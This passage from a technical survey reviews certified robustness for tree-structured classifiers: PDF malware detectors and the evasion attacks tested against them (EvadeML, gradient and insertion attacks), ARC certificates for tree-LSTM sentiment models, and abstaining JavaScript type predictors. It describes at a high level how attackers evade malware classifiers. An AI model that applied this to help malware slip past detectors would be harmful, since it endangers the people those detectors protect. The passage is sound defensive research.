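Chen and colleagues also trained a network on files with whole branches added or removed. Under a gradient attack limited to single insertions, this network classified 84.6% of malicious files correctly. Interval analysis certified none of them, so the network's accuracy against the worst single insertion could be anywhere from 0% to 84.6%.

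The network still classified 87.3% of files correctly when the same attack could insert into 41 branches, and 94.7% when it could insert into all 42. A perfect attack would never do worse with more branches available, because it could repeat the insertions that worked in one branch. This attack therefore missed some effective edits, so 84.6% is probably too high as well.

This network had a false positive rate of only about 0.15%. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier attempt to retrain a detector on evasive PDFs from the same collection, which raised the false positive rate to as high as 85%. They attribute such increases to training on altered files without properly limiting the changes, because evasive files often imitate harmless ones.

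The ensemble deletes each branch of a file in turn, runs a base network on every result and classifies the file as malicious if the base network flags any of them. If an attacker adds a branch, one of the deletions removes it and restores the original file. This gives a guarantee against one insertion without interval analysis.

The argument is weaker when the attacker adds to an existing branch. Deleting that branch also removes its original contents, so the base network must classify the file as malicious without them. The certified accuracy that Chen and colleagues gave, 99.97%, may therefore be slightly too high, since it is the ensemble's ordinary accuracy on malicious files. The ensemble's certified accuracy against two deletions is only 7.43%.

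A monotonic classifier never lowers a file's maliciousness score when the file gains a feature. If it flags a malicious file, it must also flag every version with added paths, so its design guarantees robustness to unlimited insertion. Chen and colleagues built a monotonic classifier from many small decision trees with this constraint.

Under the constraint, the classifier cannot treat any path as a sign that a file is harmless, even one that malicious files rarely contain. The constraint also gives no protection against deletion. The version with 100 trees had certificates for 7.67% of files against one deletion and for none against two. Its false positive rate was 1.78%, close to that of the unlimited-insertion model. That model had certificates for 99.03% of files against one deletion, but for about ten percentage points fewer against unlimited insertion.

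### Attacks outside the guarantees

Chen and colleagues also ran attacks that were not limited to one insertion or one deletion, since an attacker need not keep to that limit. The single-edit model classified 7.38% of files correctly after 200,000 steps of a gradient attack on the feature lists. The same attack fooled the undefended network on every file by changing at most 19 features, and the unlimited-insertion model on every file by changing at most 68.

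Few of these altered feature lists correspond to working malware. For each network, Chen and colleagues turned 495 of them back into PDFs and counted an attack as successful only if the PDF was still malicious and the network missed it. By this measure, the networks withstood 94.25% of the attacks on average.

EvadeML, which Xu, Qi and Evans published in 2016, avoids this problem. It is an evolutionary attack that edits PDF trees and runs the edited files on an isolated machine to check that they are still malicious. Chen and colleagues strengthened it and ran it against each model for three days to two weeks. It eventually evaded the undefended network, the adversarially trained network, the ensemble and the single-edit model on every starting file.

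The single-edit model took more work to evade than the undefended network. The attack needed up to 43 edits instead of two, and had to change up to 475 features instead of 133. The extra work matters to an attacker who edits files by hand, but an automated attack only has to run for longer.

The strengthened attack made little progress against the monotonic and unlimited-insertion models, so Chen and colleagues designed new versions to target the models' weaknesses. The accuracy of the monotonic classifier with 100 trees fell to 0% with at most ten feature changes. The unlimited-insertion model's accuracy fell to 44% after three weeks, when the attack stopped making progress. Chen and colleagues wrote that the attack would need further improvement to evade this model completely, so 44% is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against attacks of this kind.

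Another test used 250 files made by placing malicious content in harmless PDFs. The single-edit model, the undefended network, the adversarially trained network and the ensemble detected none of them. The monotonic classifier detected 48.8% and the unlimited-insertion model 50.8%, a difference of five files.

The guarantees do not cover a harmless file with a script added, because each certificate starts from a particular malicious file that the network already detects. The altered file may contain the script's paths without containing all the paths of any certified file. Chen and colleagues proposed an insertion property for harmless files, with a small distance to limit false alarms, but left it to future work.

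### Later PDF detectors

Other researchers had already tried to harden Hidost by retraining it. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that retraining on the files EvadeML produced made the detector robust to EvadeML, while retraining on altered feature lists was much less effective. It also proposed a detector based on "conserved" features, which are closely tied to a file's malicious behaviour.

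Two detectors from 2025, built by overlapping research teams, improve on Chen and colleagues' results under attack, but neither provides certificates. *VAPD* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same 3,514 path features but trains a network to compress and reconstruct only harmless files. The network reconstructs unfamiliar files badly, so the detector uses the size of the reconstruction error as a sign of malware. A small second network scores the compressed version, and adding this score reduced the false positive rate from 8.19% to 0.85%.

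Liu and colleagues compared VAPD with a model by Chen and colleagues that matches the unlimited-insertion model in accuracy and training time. The table shows the percentage of malicious files that each detector still caught under four attacks.

| Attack | VAPD | Unlimited-insertion model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on features | 9.8 | 0 |
| MalGAN, which adds features using a trained network | 100 | 99.2 |
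| Adaptive version of EvadeML | 94 | 44 |
| Malicious content in harmless files | 89 | 53 |

Chen and colleagues had designed the adaptive version of EvadeML to attack their own models. It could use VAPD's scores to guide its search, but nobody had adapted it to a detector that works by reconstruction. The 94% is therefore weaker evidence than the 44%, which came from an attack aimed at the known properties of the model being tested. The gradient attack evaded VAPD on about nine in ten samples, although these were feature lists rather than working PDFs.

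The other detector uses more of the file. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, rewrote each PDF object as short lines of text in an intermediate representation, a simplified code similar to assembly language. Each line gives an entry's name, type and value. A language model based on BERT turns the names and types into a list of numbers for each object, and a graph neural network combines these lists along the references between objects. The detector therefore takes a graph of the file's objects as input, without reducing it to a tree.

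The best version of the detector faced four attacks. It classified 98% of files correctly when a gradient attack changed links in the graph, 99% under an evolutionary attack on the graph, and 100% when random noise disturbed the objects' numbers. None of these three attacks had to produce a working PDF. The fourth attack placed malicious content in harmless files and checked that the results were still malicious. The detector caught all of these files, with a false positive rate of 0.07% on Contagio.

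The result on the fourth attack depended heavily on the text used to train the language model. The best version learned from about 65,000 files, including unlabeled copies of the newer files that Liu, Liu and colleagues later used as a test set. A version that learned only from the 20,000 Contagio files caught 42% of the files with malicious content inserted. When Liu, Liu and colleagues replaced the graph with a simple average over a file's objects, even the best version caught none. They did not run the adaptive version of EvadeML against this detector, so the detector's results are not directly comparable with VAPD's 94%.

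Both studies also show much higher false positive rates on newer files. The unlimited-insertion model wrongly flagged 1.89% of harmless files in Contagio, which dates from 2013, but 25.28% of those in the newer collection in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*. On VAPD's newer collection, the model's published precision and recall imply a rate of about 15%.

Part of this increase is unrelated to the guarantees, since Hidost, which has none, also went from about 0.6% to 6.6% on VAPD's collections. Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that harmless PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones. Property E may make the problem worse, because a modern file with many features is more likely to contain all the paths of some certified malicious file. The newer detectors also flagged more harmless files on newer data (2.92% for VAPD and 4.77% for the best version of the language-model detector). Nobody appears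 to have published the single-edit model's rate on newer files.

A certificate also depends on the detector reading the same tree as the victim's PDF reader. Liu, Liu and colleagues ran six existing parsers on their two collections, about 65,000 files in all, and each parser failed on between 238 and 5,971 files. Their own parser, built to repair malformed files, failed on none. Chen and colleagues used a modified parser and left out the 32 malicious test files for which they could not obtain certificates to check, so their certified percentages do not cover those files.

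At least one later PDF detector, CertRob (Gao and colleagues, 2024), does offer guarantees. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) says that CertRob uses randomised smoothing, with constraints on how the features may vary, and is meant to resist attacks on both feature lists and real files. Giri and colleagues' own detector applies smoothing to Windows programs.

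*Evasion-Resistant PDF Malware Detection Using Statistical Byte-Level Features* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Dayton, also moves away from the tree. It replaces keyword features with statistics of a file's raw and decoded bytes, including 17 new features designed with attackers in mind. Choosing test files remains a problem for all these detectors. *RIT PDFMal 2026* introduces a new benchmark and criticises existing collections for outdated samples, small size or too few features.

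## Sentence classification with guarantees against leaf edits

Chen and colleagues could apply interval analysis to PDFs directly because they had already turned each file into a fixed list of features. Some networks read the tree itself, so deleting a word changes both the network's inputs and the calculations it performs. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents Abstract Recursive Certification (ARC), a method for certifying such networks against edits to the leaves.

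### Tree-LSTMs

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a sentence and updates its state after each word. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, introduced a version that follows the sentence's parse tree. The tree-LSTM computes a state for each node from the states of its children, starting at the leaves, and classifies the sentence from the state of the root.

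ARC certifies tree-LSTMs that read constituency trees. The leaves of these trees are words, and each inner node is a phrase with two parts. A node's state consists of a hidden state h and a memory c, both lists of numbers. If the two children have hidden states h₁ and h₂ and memories c₁ and c₂, their parent's state is

c = i ⊙ u + f₁ ⊙ c₁ + f₂ ⊙ c₂

h = o ⊙ tanh(c),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network computes the new content u from h₁ and h₂. It also computes i, f₁, f₂ and o from them. These are gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. For example, if f₁ is close to 0 and f₂ is close to 1, the parent drops the left child's memory and keeps the right child's. Only the leaves take in words, and the inner nodes have no input besides their children's states.

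Tai and colleagues tested the network on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews, each with a parse tree. The task is to assign each sentence one of five labels, from very negative to very positive. Their best tree-LSTM classified 51.0% of the 2,210 test sentences correctly, compared with 46.4% for a standard LSTM.

### Edits as match-and-replace rules

ARC takes a list of rules, each with a limit on how often an attacker may use it. A rule has a match function, which finds where the rule applies, and a replace function, which lists the permitted replacements. For example, one rule could match "movie" and replace it with "film" or "movies", and another could match "to" or "the" and delete it. The attacker may edit each word at most once.

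The rule language comes from A3T, an earlier method by the same researchers. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) describes how A3T splits the rules into two groups during training. It searches for harmful edits under one group, such as deletions, and computes an interval that covers all edits under the other, such as synonyms. It computes the interval by finding every result of a single edit, then scaling the changes in proportion to the number of edits allowed. The interval method works only for edits that keep the sentence the same length, and only if the network's first layer is a simple linear one, so A3T could not handle LSTMs. It also gave no certificates for the mixed sets of edits.

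For tree-LSTMs, Zhang and colleagues tested three edits:

- Deletion removes a leaf that holds a stop word, such as "the", "to" or "of". The leaf's sibling then takes the place of their parent.
- Duplication replaces a leaf with a node that has two copies of the leaf as its children.
- Substitution replaces the word in a leaf with a synonym.

A deletion removes two nodes (the leaf and its parent), a duplication inserts two, and a substitution relabels one. Two deletions and two duplications therefore amount to eight node edits. But the rules permit only a tiny fraction of the trees within eight node edits of the original, since they don't allow deleting a word like "dull" or rearranging the phrases.

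These edits usually preserve the correct label. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary LSTM correctly labelled "this is pretty dicey material" as negative, then switched to positive when "is" became "becomes" and "pretty" and the full stop each appeared twice. Duplication can change the correct label, though, because the rule applies to any word, including "not", and "not not funny" could reasonably count as praise.

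### Splitting the edit budget and sharing states

With up to two deletions and two substitutions allowed, ARC considers nine exact budgets, from no edits to two of each kind. For every node v and exact budget s, it computes the set H_v(s) of states the node can have after exactly that many edits of each kind to the words below it.

An inner node's edits can fall in its left branch, its right branch or both, so ARC tries every way of dividing the budget:

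H_v(s) = union over s′ of { T(h, g) : h in H_left(s′), g in H_right(s − s′) },

where T is the tree-LSTM's calculation for one node. Deletion needs an extra case. If the left branch consists of d stop words and the budget includes at least d deletions, an attacker can remove the whole branch. The right branch then takes the node's place, so ARC adds the states in H_right for the budget that remains after d deletions. The same applies with left and right swapped.

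At a leaf, a substitution gives one state for each synonym. A duplication gives T(h, h), where h is the leaf's usual state.

ARC computes each set once and reuses it wherever the same branch appears in another edited tree. This saves work but does not stop the sets from growing, because each node combines every state on its left with every state on its right. ARC therefore replaces each set with a list of intervals, one for each number in the state, running from the smallest value that number takes in the set to the largest. It then needs only one interval calculation for each way of dividing a budget.

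With up to two edits of each of two kinds, there are 36 such divisions across the nine budgets. A 20-word sentence has 19 inner nodes, so ARC makes about 684 interval calculations. If six of the words are stop words and eight others have five synonyms each, the rules permit 16,302 versions of the sentence.

### One deletion in a three-word tree

Take the phrase "to the movie", with the tree root(to, phrase(the, movie)), and allow one deletion. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a state is a single number and that the network combines two children as

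T(left, right) = 0.5 × left + right.

Let the leaf states be 0.2 for "to", 0.4 for "the" and 1 for "movie". ARC then works upwards:

1. With no deletion, the state of "the movie" is 0.5 × 0.4 + 1 = 1.2.
2. With one deletion, "the" disappears and "movie" takes the phrase's place, so the state is 1.
3. With no deletion anywhere, the root's state is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1.2 = 1.3.
4. With one deletion, there are two possibilities at the root. Deleting "the" gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.1. Deleting "to" leaves "the movie" as the whole tree, and its state is 1.2 from step 1. ARC merges the two into the interval from 1.1 to 1.2.
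5. Including the unedited tree, the root's state lies between 1.1 and 1.3.

If the classifier labels a phrase positive whenever the root's state is above 1, no single deletion can change the label, and ARC certifies the phrase. In a longer sentence, the node above this phrase would receive the interval from 1.1 to 1.2 instead of two separate states.

### Results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank

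ARC can also be used in training. As with the PDF detectors, the training loss combines the network's ordinary loss with an upper bound on its worst loss under the permitted edits. Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training, data augmentation (training on randomly edited sentences), and adversarial training using HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose edits.

They measured accuracy in four ways. Ordinary accuracy uses unedited sentences. HotFlip accuracy requires the network to be right on the original and on the five edited versions that the attack ranks as most harmful. For exhaustively checked accuracy, they ran the network on every permitted version of a sentence and counted the sentence only if every answer was right. Certified accuracy counts the sentences for which ARC proves that every answer is right without trying every version. The table gives percentages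 of test sentences, with up to two edits of each kind allowed.

| Permitted edits | Training | Ordinary | HotFlip | Exhaustively checked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, substitution | Ordinary | 50.3 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 4.1 |
| | Data augmentation | 47.5 | 40.8 | 36.4 | 1.4 |
| | HotFlip | 49.5 | 43.4 | 38.4 | 1.6 |
| | ARC | 46.4 | 43.4 | 41.9 | 30.9 |
| Duplication, substitution | Ordinary | 50.3 | 33.4 | 17.9 | 0.0 |
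| | Data augmentation | 48.1 | 37.1 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| | HotFlip | 48.7 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| | ARC | 46.1 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 17.1 |
| Deletion, duplication | Ordinary | 50.3 | 40.1 | 25.7 | 0.0 |
| | Data augmentation | 47.6 | 40.6 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| | HotFlip | 49.5 | 42.7 | 32.1 | 0.0 |
| | ARC | 46.5 | 43.8 | 40.0 | 19.2 |

With deletions and substitutions, ARC training raises certified accuracy from 4.1% to 30.9% and exhaustively checked accuracy from 33.8% to 41.9%, but lowers ordinary accuracy from 50.3% to 46.4%. About 90% of the ARC-trained network's correct answers stay correct under every permitted edit, compared with 67% for the ordinary network. With duplications and substitutions, the shares are 82% and 36%.

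The HotFlip column shows that an attack can be a misleading test. With duplications and substitutions, the ordinary network has 33.4% accuracy under the attack, but the true figure is 17.9%. The HotFlip-trained network also scores slightly higher than the ARC-trained one under the attack, at 39.5% against 39.0%, while exhaustive checking puts the ARC-trained network ahead by 8.6 points.

ARC's advantage over A3T is harder to judge, because Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on networks with different designs and used the weaker of two versions of A3T. On a two-label version of the reviews, the exhaustively checked accuracy of an ARC-trained LSTM was higher than that of an A3T-trained convolutional network, by 6.8 points with deletions and substitutions and by 6.3 points with duplications and substitutions. In the 2020 paper, the stronger version of A3T reached 62.7% with duplications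 and substitutions, 1.3 points below ARC's 64.0%.

All these figures for tree-LSTMs assume that parse trees change only where a rule changes them. An attacker would edit the sentence given to a deployed classifier, and a parser would then build a new tree. If the parser groups the words differently after a deletion, the new tree may be outside the certified set.

### Certified and exhaustively checked accuracy

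For the ARC-trained networks, certified accuracy is 11 points below exhaustively checked accuracy with deletions and substitutions, and about 21 points below with each of the other two sets of edits. The gap consists of sentences for which the network classifies every version correctly but ARC fails to prove it.

The rules for dividing budgets and sharing states are exact, so the gap comes from the intervals. Suppose one edited tree gives the state (0, 1) and another gives (1, 0). ARC records only that each number lies between 0 and 1, which also allows (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the classifier's score is the sum of the two numbers minus 0.5, both real trees score 0.5, but the lowest score ARC allows is −0.5. Each node's calculation adds more slack, for the same reason as in the two-input PDF network, and the slack accumulates towards the root.

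Tighter methods exist, but they are slower. Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with POPQORN, an earlier method for certifying LSTMs, on 100 sentences with up to three substitutions. For an ordinary LSTM, POPQORN certified 28% of the sentences and ARC certified 5%, but POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per sentence while ARC took 0.17 seconds. For an LSTM trained with ARC, ARC certified 67% and POPQORN certified 22%, although POPQORN crashed on 45% of the sentences.

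Training may explain part of the tree-LSTMs' larger gap. For ordinary LSTMs on the two-label task, the gap with deletions and substitutions was only 4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues chose a maximum weight on the worst-case loss between 0.5 and 1 for those networks, but between 0.05 and 0.1 for tree-LSTMs. A smaller weight puts less pressure on the network to keep its intervals narrow. The tree-LSTMs' task also required telling "negative" from "very negative", which leaves less room for error.

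The certificates alone are therefore weak. With five labels, the most common one must cover at least 20% of the test sentences, so a classifier that always gave that label would have a certified accuracy of at least 20%. That is higher than the 17.1% and 19.2% in the table. The exhaustive check shows that the ARC-trained networks are much better than this.

Exhaustively checking every allowed version of a sentence also proves robustness, and the result is exact. For two edits of each kind on a short sentence, a defender with enough computing time could use this check instead of ARC, but it becomes impractical as the edit limits rise. Zhang and colleagues tested an ordinary LSTM with up to five duplications and five substitutions, which allowed about 10 billion versions of some sentences. ARC certified 41.7% of the test set at these limits, whereas they had stopped checking exhaustively at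 three edits of each kind. ARC took an average of 3.6 minutes to process the whole test set on one graphics processor.

### Inner nodes, larger branches and programs

Relabelling an inner node does not affect the tree-LSTMs in these tests, because they do not take those labels as input. For a network that does, ARC could add the states produced by each permitted new label, as it already does for synonyms at the leaves.

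Deleting an inner node is harder to handle. Its children move up, so its parent has three children instead of two, and this kind of tree-LSTM accepts only two. The recursive network that Paaßen attacked can take any number of children because it sums their codes. A method like ARC could compute what each branch adds to its parent's sum. If the top node of the branch stays, the branch adds its own code. If an attacker deletes that node, the branch adds the sum of what the node's children would have added, and the deletion uses one edit from the budget. Both cases can be computed using only results from lower in the tree. Insertions would take more work, because a new node can take over any consecutive run of children and the method would have to consider each run.

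Tai and colleagues also designed a tree-LSTM that sums its children's hidden states. The same idea should work there if the method keeps separate results for each word the parent might hold. Nobody appears to have built or tested either version.

ARC already accounts for the deletion of a branch containing only stop words, but counts each word as one edit. A small change to the rule would let an attacker delete any branch as a single edit. Insertion requires an interval that covers every branch an attacker might add. In Paaßen's recursive network, every number in a code lies between 0 and 1, so that range would work as the interval. A tree-LSTM's memory can grow with the number of nodes in a branch, so the rule would also need to limit the size of inserted branches. With intervals this wide, ARC would probably certify very little unless training made the network rely less on any single branch.

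In programs, renaming a variable makes the same change to every leaf that holds its name, but ARC treats each substitution as a separate choice. A limit high enough to cover the renaming would also allow an enormous number of broken programs in which the variable has several names. ARC would need a rule that applies one new name everywhere, and it would have to carry that choice through the whole tree.

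Deletion can also make a program ungrammatical, because many kinds of node must have a fixed set of children. *Learning Structural Edits via Incremental Tree Transformations* (2021), which trains a network to edit programs, replaces each deleted node with a dummy node. A certificate could use the same method, since the parent would keep the same number of children. But a tree with a dummy node is not yet a program, so the guarantee would still have to cover whatever the attacker finally submits. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (2024), lists rules for editing code and certificates for large models of code as future work.

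### Later certificates for transformers and graphs

Searches found no later certificate against structural edits for a tree-LSTM or for a transformer that reads trees. One such transformer, from *Tree-Transformer* (Harer, Reale and Chin, 2019), takes a tree as input and produces a corrected tree, for both source code and sentences.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) is the nearest extension of ARC. It covers transformers that read plain sequences of words and in which each word draws only on itself and earlier words. Such a network takes a weighted average over those words. It can update this average one word at a time by keeping a running average and a running total of the weights, so ARC can reuse states as it does for an LSTM. Deleting a word shifts every later word to a new position, so the method stores each word's meaning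 separately from its position.

The thesis tests this method on the two-label reviews, with up to two duplications and two substitutions. Certified accuracy rose from 9.1% with ordinary training to 64.8%, and exhaustively checked accuracy rose from 63.3% to 72.7%. The transformer had one layer and no layer normalisation, which is a standard component. Zhang explains that ARC does not work for transformers in which each word's representation depends on both earlier and later words, because no part of the calculation can be finished until the rest of the sentence is known. A tree transformer would have the same problem if every node depended on every other node, but might avoid it if each node depended only on the branch below it.

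Other recent work on transformers keeps the structure of the input fixed. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) checks whether small changes to the numbers that represent a fixed input can change the answer. Despite its title, *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* concerns coordinated changes to the values of input elements, not edits to a tree.

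Certificates for graph networks come closer, but most cover only some of the edits. *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024) notes that some earlier certificates cover only changes to node features and others only the removal of links. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and Semeráth, 2024) obtains tighter bounds by tracking relationships between numbers instead of separate intervals, but only for changes to node features, which correspond to relabelling. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) covers added nodes, but it bounds the number of nodes in one large graph that an attacker can make a network misclassify, which is of little use when the whole tree has a single label.

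*AGNNCert* (2025) is the most promising method for trees. It splits a graph into smaller graphs, classifies each one and takes a vote. Each changed node or link can affect only a limited number of votes, so a large enough majority is certain to survive. The guarantee covers added nodes and applies to classifying whole graphs. To use it on a labelled ordered tree, a defender would have to encode the order of the children in the graph and count every link that a node edit changes.

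## Type prediction for programs by abstaining and discarding context

ARC follows every permitted edit through the whole tree. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, instead tried to make most edits irrelevant. They let a network decline to answer, trained it on edited programs, and removed the parts of each program that a prediction did not need.

The results are dated because the networks were tiny by current standards and language models have since overtaken them. Searches turned up no later type predictor that combines the three parts. But abstaining and discarding context could also be used with other tree classifiers.

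The task is to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript. Programmers don't declare the types of variables in JavaScript but can in TypeScript, whose compiler supplied the correct answers for training. Each variable, constant and expression is a separate sample with one of nine labels: string, number, boolean, void, four types of function, or "other". The input is a graph made of the abstract syntax tree and extra edges between related parts of the program. The data came from 3,000 programs in popular GitHub projects, split equally between training, validation and testing.

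The paper's running example converts part of a colour code to a number:

```
(hex, radix) => {
  v = parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix);
  red = v >> 16;
}
```

It contains 12 samples. Both uses of hex and the call to substring are strings, and the other nine are numbers.

### A score for declining to answer

The network has a tenth output, "abstain". The training loss for a sample with correct label y is

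−log(o · p_y + p_abstain),

where p_y and p_abstain are the probabilities the network gives to the correct label and to abstaining, and o is a weight. The loss comes from an earlier method called Deep Gamblers, and it does work like a bet. If o is 3, backing a label pays off only when the likeliest label has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

Training starts with o = 9, the number of labels, so almost any informed guess is worthwhile. It then lowers o to 1, where abstaining is never worse than answering and a network that always abstained would have a loss of zero. Starting with a high o is meant to steer training away from that useless solution.

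After training, the network answers only if 1 − p_abstain reaches a threshold, which Bielik and Vechev set to obtain a chosen accuracy. In their example, a threshold of 0.9 leaves five of the 12 answers: v, parseInt, substring and the constants 1 and 16.

### Training on renamings and structural edits

The adversarial training renames variables and object fields. It also uses some edits that don't preserve semantics, such as replacing 2 with 7 or true with false. These replacements are still fair because the label is a type, and both values in each pair have the same type. Structural edits add a parameter to a function, an argument to a call or an expression that has no effect, or wrap x in a conditional that returns x either way. Training tries 20 edited versions of each sample.

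In the paper's illustration, renaming hex to color makes the network label the parameter a number and substring a boolean, each with a confidence of 0.9. Its confidence in the type of parseInt falls from 1.0 to 0.6, although the edit does not affect the type parseInt returns. A network that takes the whole program as input has to learn to ignore every irrelevant edit, and programs can be hundreds of lines long.

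### Removing edges the prediction does not need

The remaining part of the method shrinks the graph:

1. Train the network on the full graphs.
2. For each prediction, score how much each node contributed to it.
3. Find the smallest set of edge kinds that still connects the high-scoring nodes to the node whose type the network predicts.
4. Remove all other edges, train again on edited programs, and repeat for as long as the graph keeps shrinking.

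An edge's kind consists of its type and the attributes of the two nodes it joins. An integer programming solver finds the smallest set by solving a flow problem for all training samples together. Each important node sends out flow in proportion to its score, and the predicted node absorbs it. Every kind of edge that carries flow adds to the total that the solver minimizes.

Bielik and Vechev give an example in which the network predicts the label of node 1. Node 6 has a score of 0.7 and node 1 has 0.3. Node 1 needs no path to itself, so the solver only has to send 70 units of flow from node 6 to node 1. It keeps only the two kinds of edge on that path, which cuts off the whole branch under node 2. An edge between nodes 5 and 2 also remains because it is the same kind as an edge on the path, but it is harmless because node 2 is no longer connected to node 1.

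### Why an outside edit cannot change the answer

To predict the type of the parseInt call, the paper's example keeps only the function's name and the fact that the call has two arguments. It discards everything else, including what the arguments are.

For a program x, the prediction is f(α(x)), where α(x) is the retained part of the program and f is the network. Renaming hex to color changes x but not α(x), so f receives the same input and must return the same answer. The same is true of changing 16 to 7, or of making a hundred such edits at once. This proves that edits which leave α(x) unchanged cannot change the prediction, regardless of how well the network was trained.

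The proof requires the edit to leave the retained part unchanged, which is a stronger condition than editing only discarded nodes. α keeps kinds of edges, not particular edges, so an inserted node could attach to the retained part through an edge of a retained kind. Adding a third argument to parseInt, which is a permitted edit, could change the retained part directly.

Such a small part of the program is also not enough for most other predictions. Bielik and Vechev therefore trained a chain of networks, each with its own α. When one network makes a confident prediction, the method writes the type into the program and trains the next network on the remaining samples. Once parseInt has the label "number", a later network can predict that v, on the left of the same assignment, is also a number. A single network made predictions for only 17–20% of samples at the strictest setting, while a chain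 of seven or eight did so for about 30%.

### Results with and without abstaining

The table shows the five standard networks. The LSTM reads the nodes of the syntax tree as a sequence. DeepTyper, an earlier type predictor, adds a layer that links variables with the same name. The other three read graphs. For networks that cannot abstain, robustness is the percentage of samples that the network labels correctly in the original program and in every edited version the attack tries.

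| Network | Accuracy, standard training | Robustness, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.2 | 44.9 | 87.5 | 51.9 |
| DeepTyper | 88.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 55.1 |
| Graph convolutional network | 82.6 | 49.1 | 81.9 | 49.3 |
| Graph transformer | 89.3 | 47.4 | 88.3 | 50.0 |
| Gated graph network | 86.7 | 52.1 | 86.1 | 57.9 |

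With standard training, the networks were robust on 45–52% of samples. Adversarial training raised this by 0.2 to 7 points. These figures are medians of three runs. The graph convolutional network gained only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no gain because its robustness after adversarial training varied by about 3 points between runs.

The full method raised the gated graph network's robustness to 67.0%, with an accuracy of 87.7%. The graph transformer reached 62.3% robustness and 86.6% accuracy. Bielik and Vechev ended the chain with a network that never abstains, so that every sample gets an answer.

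The evaluation log in ETH SRI's *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, the code release from the researchers' laboratory, gives the counts behind the 67.0%. The gated graph network labelled 22,033 of 25,120 unedited samples correctly, and 16,819 of those answers (76%) stayed correct under every edit the attack tried. With standard training, the same network kept about 60% of its correct answers.

However, 62% of the samples in the validation data logged by ETH SRI have the label "other". A classifier that always answered "other" would be right on all of them, and no permitted edit could change its answer. If the test samples have a similar mix, this classifier would be more robust than any of the adversarially trained networks and only about five points less robust than the full method. The full method is far more accurate, but robustness of 50–60% is easy to reach on this data.

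When Bielik and Vechev set the threshold to aim for perfect accuracy, the graph transformer abstained on about 70% of samples. It was 99.93% accurate on the rest, and its robustness was 99.98%. Some of the samples it answered were probably easy, since about 13% of the validation samples are constants, such as 16, which even the standard LSTM labelled with 99.98% accuracy.

### What the measure counts as robust

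The 99.98% is not comparable with the 67.0%, because when a network can abstain, the paper counts a sample as robust if the network is right or abstains on every version of it. A network that always abstained would therefore score 100%.

In the paper's detailed results, the graph transformer answered 29.3% of unedited samples correctly. 90% of those answers, or about 26% of all samples, stayed correct under every edit.

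| Network | Always right (%) | Always right or abstaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gated graph, standard training | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| Gated graph, adversarial training | 57.9 | 57.9 |
| Gated graph, full method, answering everything | 67.0 | 67.0 |
| Gated graph, full method, abstaining | 23 | 99.0 |
| Graph transformer, full method, abstaining | 26 | 99.98 |

By the stricter measure, the abstaining networks do worse than a network with no defence, but they almost never give a wrong answer. The attack found an edit that produced a wrong answer for about 0.02% of the graph transformer's samples, compared with 48% for the undefended gated graph network (counting samples it already got wrong).

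### When abstaining helps the attacker

Abstaining is sensible for type prediction. When a prediction is uncertain, a code editor can show nothing and the programmer loses little, whereas a wrong type could mislead them. There is usually no attacker. Bielik and Vechev wanted robustness because an editor queries the network again after every change, and renaming a parameter should not change the predicted type.

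In security tasks, the value of abstaining depends on what happens to the input afterwards. If a mail system delivers every PDF on which its detector abstains, an attacker can get a malicious file through by forcing an abstention. If the system holds those files for a person to check, the malicious file does not get through, but the attacker can send thousands of borderline files to overwhelm the reviewers. Someone who wants to hide who wrote a program succeeds as soon as an authorship classifier abstains.

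The attack turned 10% of the abstaining graph transformer's correct answers into abstentions, and 24% of the gated graph network's. A defender harmed by abstentions should count these as successful attacks. The models' frequent abstentions on ordinary samples are also a problem. A malware detector that abstained on 70% of untouched files would send most of them to human reviewers, and its abstentions would not indicate tampering.

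### How hard the attack searched

Bielik and Vechev tried 1,000 sets of renamings per sample, then 300 sets that combined renaming with structural edits. They chose these numbers to approximate the true number of vulnerable samples. But the attack chose edit locations at random, so it can easily miss rare failures. If one in 1,000 of the structural versions fools the network, 300 independent random tries will find none of them about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰).

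The paper uses random search in its experiments, although it describes a better attack for renaming, in which gradients guide the choice of new names. Yefet and colleagues had already used this attack. Gradients are less help with structural edits, because an inserted expression is not a single value that an attacker can adjust. Since a stronger attack could find more failures, the 67.0% and 99.98% are upper limits on robustness to the permitted edits. A prediction is proven robust to an edit only if the edit leaves the retained part of the program unchanged.

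Such figures depend heavily on the evaluation. The attack in an earlier version of the paper made 230 tries per sample and used fewer kinds of edit, and the full method made the graph transformer robust on 83.8% of samples. The published version reports 62.3%. Its larger attack may explain much of the drop, but something else must have changed too, because the LSTM's robustness rose from 4% to 45% between the two versions.

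### Checking every renaming

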